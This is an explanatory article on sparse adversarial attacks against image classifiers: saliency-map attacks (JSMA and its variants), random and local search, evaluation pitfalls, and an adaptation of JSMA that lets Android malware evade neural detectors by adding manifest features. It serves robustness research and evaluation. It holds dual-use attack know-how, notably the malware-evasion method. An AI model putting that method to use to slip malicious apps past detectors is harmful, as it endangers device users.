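# Sparse adversarial attacks: how attackers choose which pixels to change

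## Which pixels to change, and what values to give them

A sparse adversarial attack changes only a few pixels of an image, each by as much as the attacker likes, to make an image classifier err. The altered pixels are often easy to see, but a person still recognises the picture. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, compare the threat to failing pixels, a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windshield. The attacker has to decide which pixels to change and what values to give them, and the two decisions are linked because a pixel's effect depends on its new value and on which other pixels have changed.

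An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, computes a score for each class, such as "cat" or "truck", and predicts the class with the highest score. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose raw scores are called logits. A final step, the softmax, usually turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order. An attacker can summarize the scores with the margin m, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The prediction is correct when m is positive. An altered image with a negative margin is misclassified and is called an adversarial example. An attack is untargeted if the attacker accepts any wrong class and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

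The gradient of the margin contains, for each value in the image, the rate at which the margin changes when that value alone increases slightly. Computing it takes a forward pass through the network to produce the scores, then a backward pass from the scores to the input.

An attack that uses a backward pass is a white-box attack, because it requires access to the model's internals. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes score-based attacks, which use the model's scores, from decision-based attacks, which use only the chosen label. A score-based attacker can compute the margin after every trial and learn whether a change helped, whereas a decision-based attacker learns nothing until the label flips. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) adds transfer attacks, in which the attacker trains a substitute model,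 runs a white-box attack on it, and hopes that the result also fools the real model.

### Counting changed pixels

The l0 distance between two images is the number of pixels in which they differ, whatever the size of each difference. For grey images x and x′ it is simply the number of positions i at which xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ. A colour pixel has three values, one each for red, green and blue, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count it as changed if any of the three differs. Croce and Hein write the same rule as

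l0(x, x′) = Σᵢ maxⱼ 𝟙(xᵢⱼ ≠ x′ᵢⱼ),

where i runs over the pixels, j runs over the three channels, and 𝟙 equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Most research on adversarial examples has used other distances. The l∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, and the l2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change. With values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual limits on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, are 8/255 for l∞ and 0.5 for l2; Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use both in *Adversarial Frontiers*. Under the l∞ limit, an attacker may shift every value, but only by up to about 3% of its range. Turning one colour pixel from black to white breaks both limits, with an l∞ distance of 1 and an l2 distance of √3, or about 1.73. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives almost the same l2 distance, 1.74, but changes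 all 1,024 pixels. The two kinds of attack therefore search quite different sets of images, and Scionis and colleagues warn that a model robust to small changes everywhere may be much weaker against sparse ones.

Some attacks count channel values instead of pixels. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) treats a CIFAR-10 image as 3,072 numbers that the attacker can change individually. The same numerical budget then allows much less change, since 24 pixels contain 72 channel values. Croce and colleagues tested their random search, Sparse-RS, both ways on a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist another kind of perturbation. The model was wrong on 81.0% of test images when the attack could change 24 pixels, and on 38.3% when it could change 24 channel values. They call the two settings "not directly comparable", so readers need to know which one a paper's budget refers to.

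Sparse attacks also differ in their goal. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest l0 distance at which the margin turns negative. A fixed-budget attack takes a pixel budget k and looks for any error within k changed pixels, usually by minimizing the margin. One run of a minimum-norm attack gives results for every budget, because it returns a pixel count for each image. A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each k, but it can use all k pixels from the start because it doesn't have to minimize the number it changes.

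An attack built for one task can score poorly on the other. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), the minimum-norm attack σ-zero left 19–37% of test images correctly classified on nine robust CIFAR-10 models at k = 20, while a combination of three fixed-budget runs left 4.7–13.7%. The difference in task probably explains only part of this gap, because the attacks also search differently.

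### More candidates than anyone can try

Papers on sparse attacks often use three image collections. MNIST consists of grey handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. CIFAR-10 images have 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. ImageNet photographs, usually resized to 224 × 224, have 50,176 pixels.

A colour pixel with 256 levels per channel can take nearly 17 million values. Attackers often consider only the eight corners, where every channel is at its minimum or maximum. If the margin varied linearly with the pixel's three channels, it would always be lowest at a corner. Neural networks are not linear, so an intermediate colour may occasionally give a lower margin.

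Even with this shortcut, the number of candidates grows very quickly. An attacker who changes exactly k pixels of a CIFAR-10 image has "1,024 choose k" sets of pixels to pick from, and 8ᵏ ways to colour each set.

| Pixels changed | Candidates for one CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 |
| 2 | 3.4 × 10⁷ |
| 3 | 9.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| 20 | 6 × 10⁵⁹ |

Testing every five-pixel candidate for a single 32×32 image would take more than 9,000 years at a million evaluations per second. An ImageNet image has about 9 × 10²⁵ such candidates, and even changing one pixel at a time to each corner of the RGB cube takes 401,408 evaluations. A general shortcut is also unlikely. Cinà and colleagues note in *σ-zero* that finding solutions with the smallest l0 norm is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

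For l∞ and l2 attacks the standard way round such a search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, write one step as

δ ← Π(δ + α · s(∇L)).

Here δ is the current change to the image, L is a loss that grows as the model does worse, and ∇L is its gradient. The function s turns the gradient into a direction (for l∞ it keeps only the signs), α is the step size, and Π moves the result to the nearest change within the budget. Under an l∞ budget, Π clips each value that exceeds the limit. Repeating this small step many times produces a strong attack.

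This scheme breaks down under an l0 budget because the set of allowed changes is not convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. Take k = 1 and two altered images, one with a change at the top left and one with a change at the bottom right. Their average has changes in both places, so it is over budget. Π has to keep the changes to k pixels and reset all the others to their original values, so a pixel outside the chosen set loses its progress after every step. Even if the gradient points towards changing that pixel at every step, it enters the set only if a single step changes it by more than the total change to a pixel already there. Zhong and Liu report that PGD with this projection is very likely to get stuck at a local optimum, a point that no small step improves.

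The size of the changes is also a problem. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, but changing a pixel from black to white is the largest change possible. The gradient at the pixel's original value may be a poor guide to the effect of that change.

### A classifier with four pixels

An example small enough to check by hand shows both difficulties. The image has four black pixels, a, b, c and d, and the attacker may turn any of them white. Black is 0, white is 1, and the margin is

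m = 3 − 2a − b − c − 2bc.

The last term is an interaction that lowers the margin by a further 2, but only if b and c are both white. Pixel d has no effect.

| White pixels | Margin m |
|---|---|
| none | 3 |
| a | 1 |
| b | 2 |
| c | 2 |
| d | 3 |
| a, b | 0 |
| a, c | 0 |
| a, d | 1 |
| b, c | −1 |
| b, d | 2 |
| c, d | 2 |

If the attacker can change only two pixels, the attack succeeds only by turning b and c white. (A margin of 0 is a tie between two classes and does not count as a success.) But a on its own is twice as effective as b or c, so an attacker who ranks the pixels individually and changes the top two will choose a and either b or c, and fail. An attacker who starts with a and keeps adding pixels succeeds only once a, b and c are all white, which gives a margin of −3 but uses one more pixel than necessary.

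PGD fails on this example too. Suppose pixels can pass through shades of grey, the step size is 0.25, and each step follows the gradient itself. At the black image, the slopes of the margin are −2 for a, −1 for b, −1 for c and 0 for d. The first step brings a to 0.5 and both b and c to 0.25. Only two pixels may stay changed, so the projection keeps a and one of the tied pair, say b, and resets c to 0. The interaction steepens the slope for c from −1 towards −3 as b brightens. But the projection resets c to black after every step, so c never gets past 0.75, and b is already white by the time c can reach that value. The attack stops at a and b with a margin of 0. Longer steps let c replace b, but b then replaces c, and a always stays.

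In a four-pixel image, an attacker can try all ten candidates of one or two pixels and find the pair b and c. A real image has too many candidates to try them all, as the table for CIFAR-10 shows.

### Measures of success, and how each can mislead

The success rate is the share of correctly classified images that an attack turns into errors. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy.

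Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 810 of those. The success rate is 90%, the robust accuracy 9% and the robust error 91%. If a worse model classifies only 600 images correctly and the attack succeeds on 510 of them, the success rate drops to 85%, but 90 images are still classified correctly, so the robust accuracy is again 9%. Reporting only robust accuracy would therefore leave out the 400 images that the second model got wrong without any attack. The success rate alone doesn't show what share of all the images each model still classifies correctly under attack. Papers also differ in how they define the success rate. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a share of the whole dataset, which makes it in effect the robust error.

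All of these figures depend on the budget, sometimes enough to reverse a ranking. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that at k = 20, Sparse-RS reduces a standard ImageNet model's robust accuracy to 20.0%, while one version of the gradient-based Sparse-PGD reduces it to 23.9%. At k = 50, Sparse-PGD is stronger, reducing it to 3.7%, compared with 5.3% for Sparse-RS. Scionis and colleagues found that model rankings also change with the budget. When they varied the l2 limit on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 models moved by at least five places. They recommend reporting robust accuracy as a curve over all budgets.

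An attack's success rate means very little without a limit on how much the attack can change. In the *σ-zero* experiments, the older elastic-net attack fooled one robust CIFAR-10 model on 100% of images when it could change any number of channel values, but on 16.3% when the limit was 24. σ-zero fooled the same model on 100% and 76.5%. Mahmood and Rathbun give a similar warning about comparisons across papers. Square Attack has a reported success rate of 92.2% and ZO-ADMM has 100% (98% in their own table), but only Square Attack had to stay within a fixed distance of the original image, so its lower figure doesn't show that it is weaker.

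Mean and median pixel counts have a different weakness. A failed attack has no pixel count, so if an author leaves the failures out, an attack that breaks only the easy images appears to need few pixels. Croce and Hein compared two attacks on a simplified version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. SparseFool always succeeded, with a median of 101 pixels, and CornerSearch succeeded on 93.26% of images, with a median of 50. The gap is too wide for the missing 7% to explain, but failures could decide the order when two attacks are close. *σ-zero* counts a failure as infinitely many pixels, which removes this bias and makes the median infinite once more than half of the attempts fail. A median also doesn't show how many pixels the hard images need. The mean for CornerSearch was 106.7 pixels, more than twice its median.

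A query is one evaluation of the model on one input, and the usual measure of a black-box attack's efficiency is the number of queries it uses. The mean can mislead here too, because a minority of images can account for most of the queries. Against one ImageNet model with k = 150, Sparse-RS fooled the model on every image with a mean of 171 queries but a median of 25. White-box attacks also use backward passes, which papers count differently. Scionis and colleagues count each backward pass as one query, while *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts it as two forward passes. A run of 10,000 steps with one forward and one backward pass each therefore counts as 20,000 units under the first convention and 30,000 under the second.

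The most serious problem with all the measures of strength is that a failed attack doesn't prove the model can't be fooled with that many pixels. Carlini and Wagner point out that attacks give only an upper bound on robustness, and that a lower bound requires a mathematical proof. In the four-pixel example, a search that ends with a, b and c white would report a distance of three, although the true minimum is two. On real models the error can be large. One CIFAR-10 model trained against sparse attacks kept a robust accuracy of 85.8% at k = 20 under σ-zero, but only 58.0% under GRS, the gradient-guided random search of November 2026. Results also depend on the software used to run the attack. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues scored attacks from 0 to 100% by how close they came to the best result of all the attacks tested, and one widely used gradient attack scored 90.9% in one code library and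 26% in another.

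## Choosing pixels with a saliency map (JSMA)

A simple way to avoid trying every combination is to estimate each pixel's influence from the gradient and change the most influential pixels first. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced an attack based on this idea, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first l0 attack. JSMA is a white-box, targeted attack. The attacker picks a wrong class t, such as "7" for an image of a 0, and changes pixels until the network predicts t.

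### The forward derivative

The attack starts by computing the network's Jacobian matrix, which Papernot and colleagues call the forward derivative. Its entry for pixel i and class j is ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output for class j changes when pixel i alone gets slightly brighter. For MNIST, which has 784 pixels per image and ten classes, the matrix has 7,840 entries. Earlier attacks differentiated the cost function used in training, which gives only one number per pixel. The Jacobian gives a separate number for each class, so an attacker can look for pixels that raise the output for one particular class and lower the outputs for the others.

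Papernot and colleagues compute the matrix layer by layer, from the input to the output. Layer k multiplies the values Hₖ₋₁ of the previous layer by weights Wₖ, adds biases bₖ and applies an activation function f. By the chain rule,

∂Hₖ/∂xᵢ = f′(WₖHₖ₋₁ + bₖ) × (Wₖ · ∂Hₖ₋₁/∂xᵢ),

so the derivatives of each layer follow from those of the layer before. At the input, the derivative is 1 for pixel i itself and 0 for every other pixel. Backward passes give the same matrix one class at a time, which is less work when a network has far more pixels than classes.

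"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" first tests the idea on a tiny network with two inputs, trained to compute the logical AND of the rounded inputs. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 raised the output from 0.11 to 0.95. Both values round to 0, so the correct output is 0 in both cases. The derivative of the output has a sharp peak in this region and is small when either input is close to 0, so an attacker can use it to find where a small change will have a large effect.

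### One map for brightening pixels and one for darkening them

To make the network predict t, the attacker wants pixels that raise the output for t and lower the outputs for the other classes. Let αᵢ be the derivative of the target's output with respect to pixel i, and βᵢ the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs. The saliency of a pixel that the attacker may brighten is

S⁺(i) = 0 if αᵢ < 0 or βᵢ > 0, and αᵢ · |βᵢ| otherwise.

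The first condition excludes pixels that would lower the target class's score when brightened. The second excludes pixels that would raise the combined score of the other classes. Among the remaining pixels, the product is largest where brightening strongly raises the target's score and strongly lowers the combined score of the others.

For darkening, the signs are reversed:

S⁻(i) = 0 if αᵢ > 0 or βᵢ < 0, and |αᵢ| · βᵢ otherwise.

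Papernot and colleagues define the maps using the network's output probabilities, but in their experiments they compute them from the logits, the ten values of the last hidden layer. They explain that the softmax between the logits and the probabilities produces extreme derivatives, which make the maps less accurate.

The second condition matters only with logits. Probabilities add up to 1, so if the target's probability rises, the others must fall by the same total amount. This means βᵢ = −αᵢ, so the saliency of every pixel with a positive αᵢ is αᵢ². Logits have no fixed sum, so changing a pixel can raise the target's logit and those of the other classes together.

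Later experiments don't settle whether JSMA works better with probabilities or logits. Carlini and Wagner tested both versions with random target classes. The attack changed an average of 45 pixels with probabilities and 56 with logits on MNIST, but 110 and 58 on CIFAR-10. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, counted only the easiest target for each image and found a much larger gap on MNIST, 17.9 pixels with probabilities and 52.0 with logits.

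The choice between probabilities and logits matters most against defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first one. Carlini and Wagner found that distillation raised the sum of the logits' absolute values from 5.8 to 482 on average. With logits this large, the softmax is so close to certainty that its gradient rounds to zero, and the attacker can't use it to rank pixels. In Wiyatno and Xu's tests on a distilled MNIST network, JSMA succeeded on 0.1% of images with probabilities and on 100% with logits. Carlini and Wagner had reported that the logit version fails too, a disagreement that Wiyatno and Xu point out but don't explain.

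### Two pixels at a time, and no way back

Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues score pixels in pairs. In their example, one pixel has a target derivative of 5, but its derivatives for the other classes sum to 0.1, so it fails the second condition. The other pixel has a target derivative of −0.5 and a sum of −6 for the other classes, so it fails the first. Each pixel alone has a saliency of zero. Adding their derivatives gives α = 4.5 for the target class and β = −5.9 for the other classes, so the pair meets both conditions and has a score of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55.

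Pairing lets one pixel make up for a small flaw in the other, but it doesn't detect interactions. A pair's derivatives are sums of the two pixels' individual derivatives, so pixels that work only together score no higher than they would based on their separate effects. Pairing adds even less when the map uses probabilities, because the score becomes (αₚ + α_q)² and the best pair is the two pixels with the highest positive derivatives.

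At each step the attack computes the forward derivative at the current image, so later choices take account of earlier ones. It scores every pair of remaining pixels, sets the best pair to white and removes both pixels from the list of candidates. It stops when the network predicts the target, when it reaches the pixel limit or when it runs out of candidates. Papernot and colleagues call this a best-first search without backtracking. The attack never restores a pixel that has turned out to be unnecessary.

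Papernot and colleagues set the pixels straight to white because smaller increases required the attack to change more pixels, and they wanted to change as few as possible.

The four-pixel classifier from the previous section, with margin m = 3 − 2a − b − c − 2bc, shows what can go wrong. Suppose it has two classes, with logits m/2 for the correct one and −m/2 for the target. The score of a pair of pixels is then the square of half their combined slope.

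| Pair | JSMA score at the black image | Margin after whitening the pair |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 2.25 | 0 |
| a, c | 2.25 | 0 |
| a, d | 1 | 1 |
| b, c | 1 | −1 |
| b, d | 0.25 | 2 |
| c, d | 0.25 | 2 |

The only pair that succeeds, b and c, has the same score as a and d, although d has no effect. JSMA starts with a and either b or c, say b, and reaches a margin of 0. Now that b is white, the slope for c has steepened from −1 to −3, so the new derivatives reflect the interaction. Swapping a for c would complete the attack with two pixels, but JSMA can't undo its change to a. The only remaining pair is c and d, so JSMA whitens both and succeeds with a margin of −3 after changing all four pixels.

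### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading handwritten digits. This version classified 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly. They took 10,000 images each from the training, validation and test sets and tried to make the network classify every image as each of the nine other digits, a total of 270,000 attempts. The attack could change up to 14.5% of the pixels in an image, which allows 56 steps of two pixels each, or 112 pixels.

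The attack reached its target in 97.10% of attempts. A successful attack changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of the 784, and took less than a second. Success rates on the three sets were between 97.05% and 97.19%, so images from the network's own training data were no harder to attack. Raising the limit above 14.5% increased the success rate only a little. Some combinations of digit and target needed many more pixels than others. Retraining the network on attacked digits made the attack somewhat harder.

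These figures are for targeted attacks, so an image that the network misread as a wrong digit other than the target counted as a failure. An attacker who accepts any error needs only the easiest of the nine targets, and would succeed more often while changing fewer pixels.

Darkening pixels worked less well, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. The successful attempts changed 3.62% of the pixels on average. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing ink leaves the network with less information for recognising the new digit. The black background may also contribute. Most pixels in an MNIST image are already black and can't get any darker, but the map's scores don't account for how much a pixel can still change.

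Papernot and colleagues also had JSMA turn a completely black image into each digit. A person can recognise the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5, and the group took this as a sign that the maps find pixels relevant to the class. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with a stronger attack, none of the results looked like the target digit. An image can therefore fool the network without containing a recognisable shape, so the shapes JSMA produced are weak evidence of what the network requires.

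### Whether people could still read the digits

An attacked digit is an adversarial example only if a person still reads it correctly. Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them whether each picture showed a digit and, if so, which one. The study had three parts, with 74, 184 and 203 participants. These total 461, so some people presumably took part more than once.

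The first group saw unaltered images. They recognised 97.4% as digits and named 95.3% correctly. The second group saw 1,707 images with varying numbers of whitened pixels. When JSMA had changed at most 112 of the 784 pixels (14.29%), its limit in the main experiment, participants recognised 95% as digits and named 90% correctly. Above that limit, they named only 71% correctly.

People could still read most of the attacked digits, but they misread about twice as many as in the unaltered set. Papernot and colleagues asked participants to name the digit, not whether the picture looked altered, so their study doesn't support their claim that humans cannot perceive the perturbation. The changes were easy to measure, because the squared differences between neighbouring pixels always added up to more in the attacked images than in the originals.

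The third group saw 5,355 images in which the attack had changed the pixels by different amounts. For changes of up to 0.7 of the full range, people read the digits about as well as the originals. For changes of the full range, accuracy fell to about 90%. An attacker can therefore make the digits easier to read by changing each pixel less, but this requires changing more pixels. Wiyatno and Xu measured this trade-off on MNIST with their own variant of JSMA. When they used steps of 0.1 and limited each pixel's total change to 0.5, the average number of changed pixels rose from 14.9 to 31.5, while the l2 distance fell from 3.04 to 1.71.

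### The cost of searching all pairs

An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels. Scoring a pair takes two additions and a multiplication, without running the network again, so the search is fast. An average successful attack takes 16 steps and scores about 4.7 million pairs. Combey and colleagues report that a laptop with two processor cores needs two seconds to turn one digit into all nine others.

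The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. JSMA treats each colour channel of each pixel as a separate feature, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features and about 4.7 million pairs. A 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph has 150,528 features and about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ pairs, all of which the attack would have to score at every step. Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet network takes larger images of 299 × 299 pixels, and they estimated that JSMA would need 2³⁶ operations per step. They reported its success rate on ImageNet as 0% because they could not run it at this size, so the figure doesn't show that the network resists the attack. They also tried JSMA without pairs and found that its success "falls off dramatically", but gave no figure. *SparseFool* (2018) leaves JSMA out of its ImageNet comparison because it requires too much computation.

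Croce and colleagues later adapted the idea to ImageNet by dropping the pair search. JSMA-CE ranks pixels by the gradient of the cross-entropy, a standard training loss that grows as the probability of the correct class falls. With 50 pixels, it raised the robust error of two standard networks to 42.6% and 39.6%. Their random search, Sparse-RS, reached 98.2% and 95.8% with the same budget and no gradients. JSMA-CE did slightly better, at 49.6% and 44.8%, when they replaced the exact gradient with an estimate from the model's outputs. This suggests that following the exact ranking closely gave little advantage.

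*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) found similar evidence on five ImageNet models when it compared the gradient's ranking of new pixels with a ranking by their true effect on the margin. The rank correlation was only 0.06 to 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

Even on small images, JSMA changes many more pixels than necessary. With random targets, Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack needed 16 pixels on average on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, while the better version of JSMA needed 45 and 58. *SparseFool* reports perturbations 2.9 times sparser than JSMA's on MNIST, and in Croce and Hein's comparison JSMA had a median of 46 pixels against 7 for CornerSearch. JSMA's figure of 32 pixels is therefore a poor estimate of how many an attacker needs. JSMA's main advantage over Carlini and Wagner's attack was speed. It was two to ten times faster in their tests,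 once they optimized its code.

### Variants that change the rule

The original attack requires the attacker to choose a target class and whether to brighten or darken pixels. Wiyatno and Xu removed both requirements in two steps. Their non-targeted JSMA lowers the score of the correct class instead of raising the score of a chosen wrong one. It applies the original rules to the correct class but swaps them, using the darkening rule to choose which pixels to brighten and the brightening rule to choose which to darken. The attack stops when the network predicts any other class.

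At each step, maximal JSMA considers both increasing and decreasing pixel values for every class, correct or not, and makes the change with the highest score. It records past changes so that it doesn't alternately brighten and darken the same pixel. With no limit on the number of pixels, it succeeded on 100% of MNIST images with an average of 14.9 changed pixels, and on 99.9% of CIFAR-10 images with an average of 17.4 changed values.

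The maximal version didn't always need fewer pixels than the original. In a further comparison on retrained networks, it needed 14.1 pixels on MNIST against 17.9 for the original, but 19.1 on CIFAR-10 against 15.5. For the original attack, Wiyatno and Xu counted only the easiest target for each image, which an attacker can't know without running the attack on all nine. The main practical advantage of the maximal version is that it doesn't need those separate runs.

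Combey and colleagues changed the saliency formula itself. Their first change deals with a flaw that Carlini and Wagner had noticed in the logit version, which gives every class other than the target the same weight. If brightening a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15, JSMA may reject the pixel, even though the least likely class has no real chance of winning. Weighted JSMA multiplies each class's derivative by the probability that the network currently gives that class:

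βᵢ = Σⱼ≠ₜ Fⱼ · ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ,

where Fⱼ is the probability and Zⱼ the logit of class j. Suppose the same pixel also lowers the logit of the correct class by 5, and that this class has a probability of 0.9 while the least likely class has almost none. The unweighted sum is −5 + 15 = 10, so JSMA rejects the pixel. The weighted sum is about −4.5, so the weighted version accepts it with a score of 45.

The weights also follow from the softmax. The derivative of the logarithm of the target's probability is

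∂ log Fₜ/∂xᵢ = (1 − Fₜ) · ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − Σⱼ≠ₜ Fⱼ · ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ.

If the target's derivative is positive and the weighted sum is negative, both terms raise the target's probability. The original conditions don't guarantee this, because the unweighted sum can be negative while the weighted sum is positive.

Taylor JSMA keeps these weights but also multiplies each derivative by 1 − xᵢ, which is how much the pixel can still increase before it reaches white. A pixel at 0.9 can increase by only 0.1, so it has little effect even if its derivatives are large. If its derivatives are twice those of a black pixel, its score is four times the black pixel's under the weighted rule but only one twenty-fifth of it under the Taylor rule.

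Combey and colleagues compared the three rules on test images that their networks classified correctly, again trying all nine targets. Each attack could take up to 56 steps. The CIFAR-10 averages count channel values, not pixels.

| | JSMA | Weighted JSMA | Taylor JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, success rate | 87.34% | 96.98% | 98.68% |
| MNIST, mean changed pixels | 44.63 | 38.10 | 35.50 |
| CIFAR-10, success rate | 84.91% | 94.99% | 96.96% |
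| CIFAR-10, mean changed values | 46.13 | 38.82 | 37.45 |

The averages cover only successful attacks. The better attacks needed fewer changes on average, even though they also succeeded on harder images. They were also faster because they took fewer steps. On the first 1,000 MNIST test images, JSMA took 3,964 seconds and the Taylor version took 2,797.

The original JSMA succeeded in 87% of attempts in Combey and colleagues' experiment, compared with 97% in Papernot and colleagues'. Both experiments attacked a LeNet, and Combey and colleagues attribute the lower rate to theirs being more accurate. The two networks had almost the same test accuracy, 99.49% and 99.41%, but theirs fitted its training data better. When they trained a less accurate network, JSMA's success rate on 1,000 images rose to 96.7%.

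They also combined their formulas with Wiyatno and Xu's variants to attack a network that recognises German traffic signs, counting any wrong class as a success.

| Attack on 1,000 traffic signs | Success rate | Mean changed values | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted JSMA | 91.35% | 20.66 | 3,604 |
| Non-targeted, weighted | 95.31% | 17.63 | 760 |
| Non-targeted, Taylor | 96.87% | 15.86 | 660 |
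| Maximal JSMA | 98.44% | 18.99 | 7,470 |
| Maximal, weighted | 99.37% | 15.52 | 6,302 |
| Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack | 97.81% | 13.56 | 260,751 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack still changed the fewest values, but it took about three days, while the non-targeted Taylor version took eleven minutes. The variants are therefore useful for quick tests.

None of the variants would do better on the four-pixel classifier. With only two classes, the weights don't change the order of the pairs, and because all the pixels start out black, they have the same Taylor factor. Every variant first picks a and either b or c, and none restores a pixel after turning it white. The new formulas improve the estimate of each pixel's effect but don't change the search.

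### Malware, where the attacker can only add features

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, adapted JSMA to attack programs that detect malicious Android apps. Their detectors take 545,333 features for each app as input, such as permissions and hardware access. A feature is 1 if the app has it and 0 if not. The data came from DREBIN, a collection of 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps.

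An attacker who changes such a list must keep the malware working. Removing a feature could break the app, so Grosse and colleagues only add features, and only ones from the manifest, a file in which an app declares its components and permissions. Adding an entry there takes one line and, they argue, doesn't interfere with what the app does. This restriction leaves fewer than half of the features available. They add at most 20, because the average app has 48 features and would still be of ordinary size with 20 more.

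The selection rule is simpler than for images. The detector has two classes, harmless and malicious, and Grosse and colleagues use its probabilities, so any change that raises the probability of one class lowers the other by the same amount, making a second condition unnecessary. At each step, the attack computes the derivatives and adds the permitted feature that most increases the probability of "harmless". It stops if no permitted feature has a positive derivative.

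Pixel values can change gradually, but on MNIST, JSMA turned black pixels white in a single step. This is much like the jump from 0 to 1 that Grosse and colleagues see as a difficulty images don't have, since their features can't take values in between.

They tested 35 combinations of network size and training mix. Between 35% and 84% of previously detected malware escaped detection, with a rate of about 60% to 80% for most networks. The attack added an average of 10.5 to 17.8 features. These rates are lower than the 97% on digits, but the attacker here could change far fewer features and only in one direction. In a later version, *Adversarial examples for malware detection*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2017) report misleading their detector on 63% of all malware samples.

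Giving the detector fewer features didn't help. When Grosse and colleagues trained networks on manifest features alone, up to 99% of the malware evaded detection, compared with about 62% for the regular networks. A detector trained this way relies entirely on the part of the app that the attacker can edit.

Researchers still use JSMA on data other than images. For example, *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) applies it to data from industrial control systems.

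## Greedy local search using only the model's scores (LocSearchAdv)

JSMA ranks pixels by the network's derivatives, so it doesn't work for an attacker who can only send images to a model and read its output. That attacker has to find influential pixels by changing them and observing how the output changes. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) describes two such attacks. RandAdv changes pixels at random, while LocSearchAdv uses the results of each round to choose which pixels to try next. Earlier black-box attacks trained a substitute network and relied on transfer, but these two query the target model directly and need neither a substitute nor training data.

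### Testing random pixels

RandAdv picks a random pixel, changes its value by a large amount and checks whether the model still predicts the correct label. It then restores the pixel and tries another. It is a decision-based attack because it needs only the model's predicted label. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan call a pixel critical if changing it alone causes an error, and RandAdv succeeds on an image if it finds at least one critical pixel.

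The attack works on normalized images, in which dark values are negative and bright values positive. In each colour channel it replaces the value v with

p · sign(v),

where p sets the strength of the change. A bright value becomes p and a dark one becomes −p. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tried p = 1, 5, 10 and 100 on 1,000 test images from each collection, with half as many trials as the image has pixels. Critical pixels became more common as p grew. For the much larger ImageNet photographs they changed random sets of 50 pixels at once, about 0.1% of the image, and allowed 5,000 trials.

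A large p takes the pixel out of the valid range. At p = 100, a bright value can end up far brighter than white, which no image file can contain, so an error at that strength doesn't show that a real picture could fool the model. A later version in Royal Bank of Canada's *advertorch / attacks / localsearch.py* (2018), part of the AdverTorch attack library, avoids this by trying only the lowest and highest valid values. It gives all three channels the same value, so it tests black and white but not the other six corners of the RGB cube.

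RandAdv also doesn't use the results of failed trials. If changing a pixel halves the model's confidence but leaves the label the same, the attack discards that pixel like any other that fails.

### One round of LocSearchAdv

LocSearchAdv is a score-based attack because it uses the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. In each round, it tries to lower this probability by changing a few pixels in the image from the previous round.

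The attack begins with a random 10% of the pixels as candidates, about 102 on a CIFAR-10 image and 5,017 on an ImageNet photograph. It changes each candidate on its own, using RandAdv's formula, records the model's probability for the correct class, and undoes the change before testing the next. It then selects the t pixels whose changes gave the lowest probabilities and changes all t together. If the model now predicts a wrong class, the attack stops.

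Otherwise it draws a square around each pixel it has just changed, reaching d pixels in every direction. The pixels in these squares are the candidates for the next round, and the attack continues for at most R rounds. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan used t = 5, d = 5 and R = 150, so the attack can change up to 750 pixels. After changing a pixel, the attack leaves it alone for 30 rounds so that it doesn't keep returning to the most sensitive pixels.

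During the search, the attack raises the probe strength p when the model remains almost certain of the correct class after the selected probes, and lowers p when the average probability falls below about 0.3.

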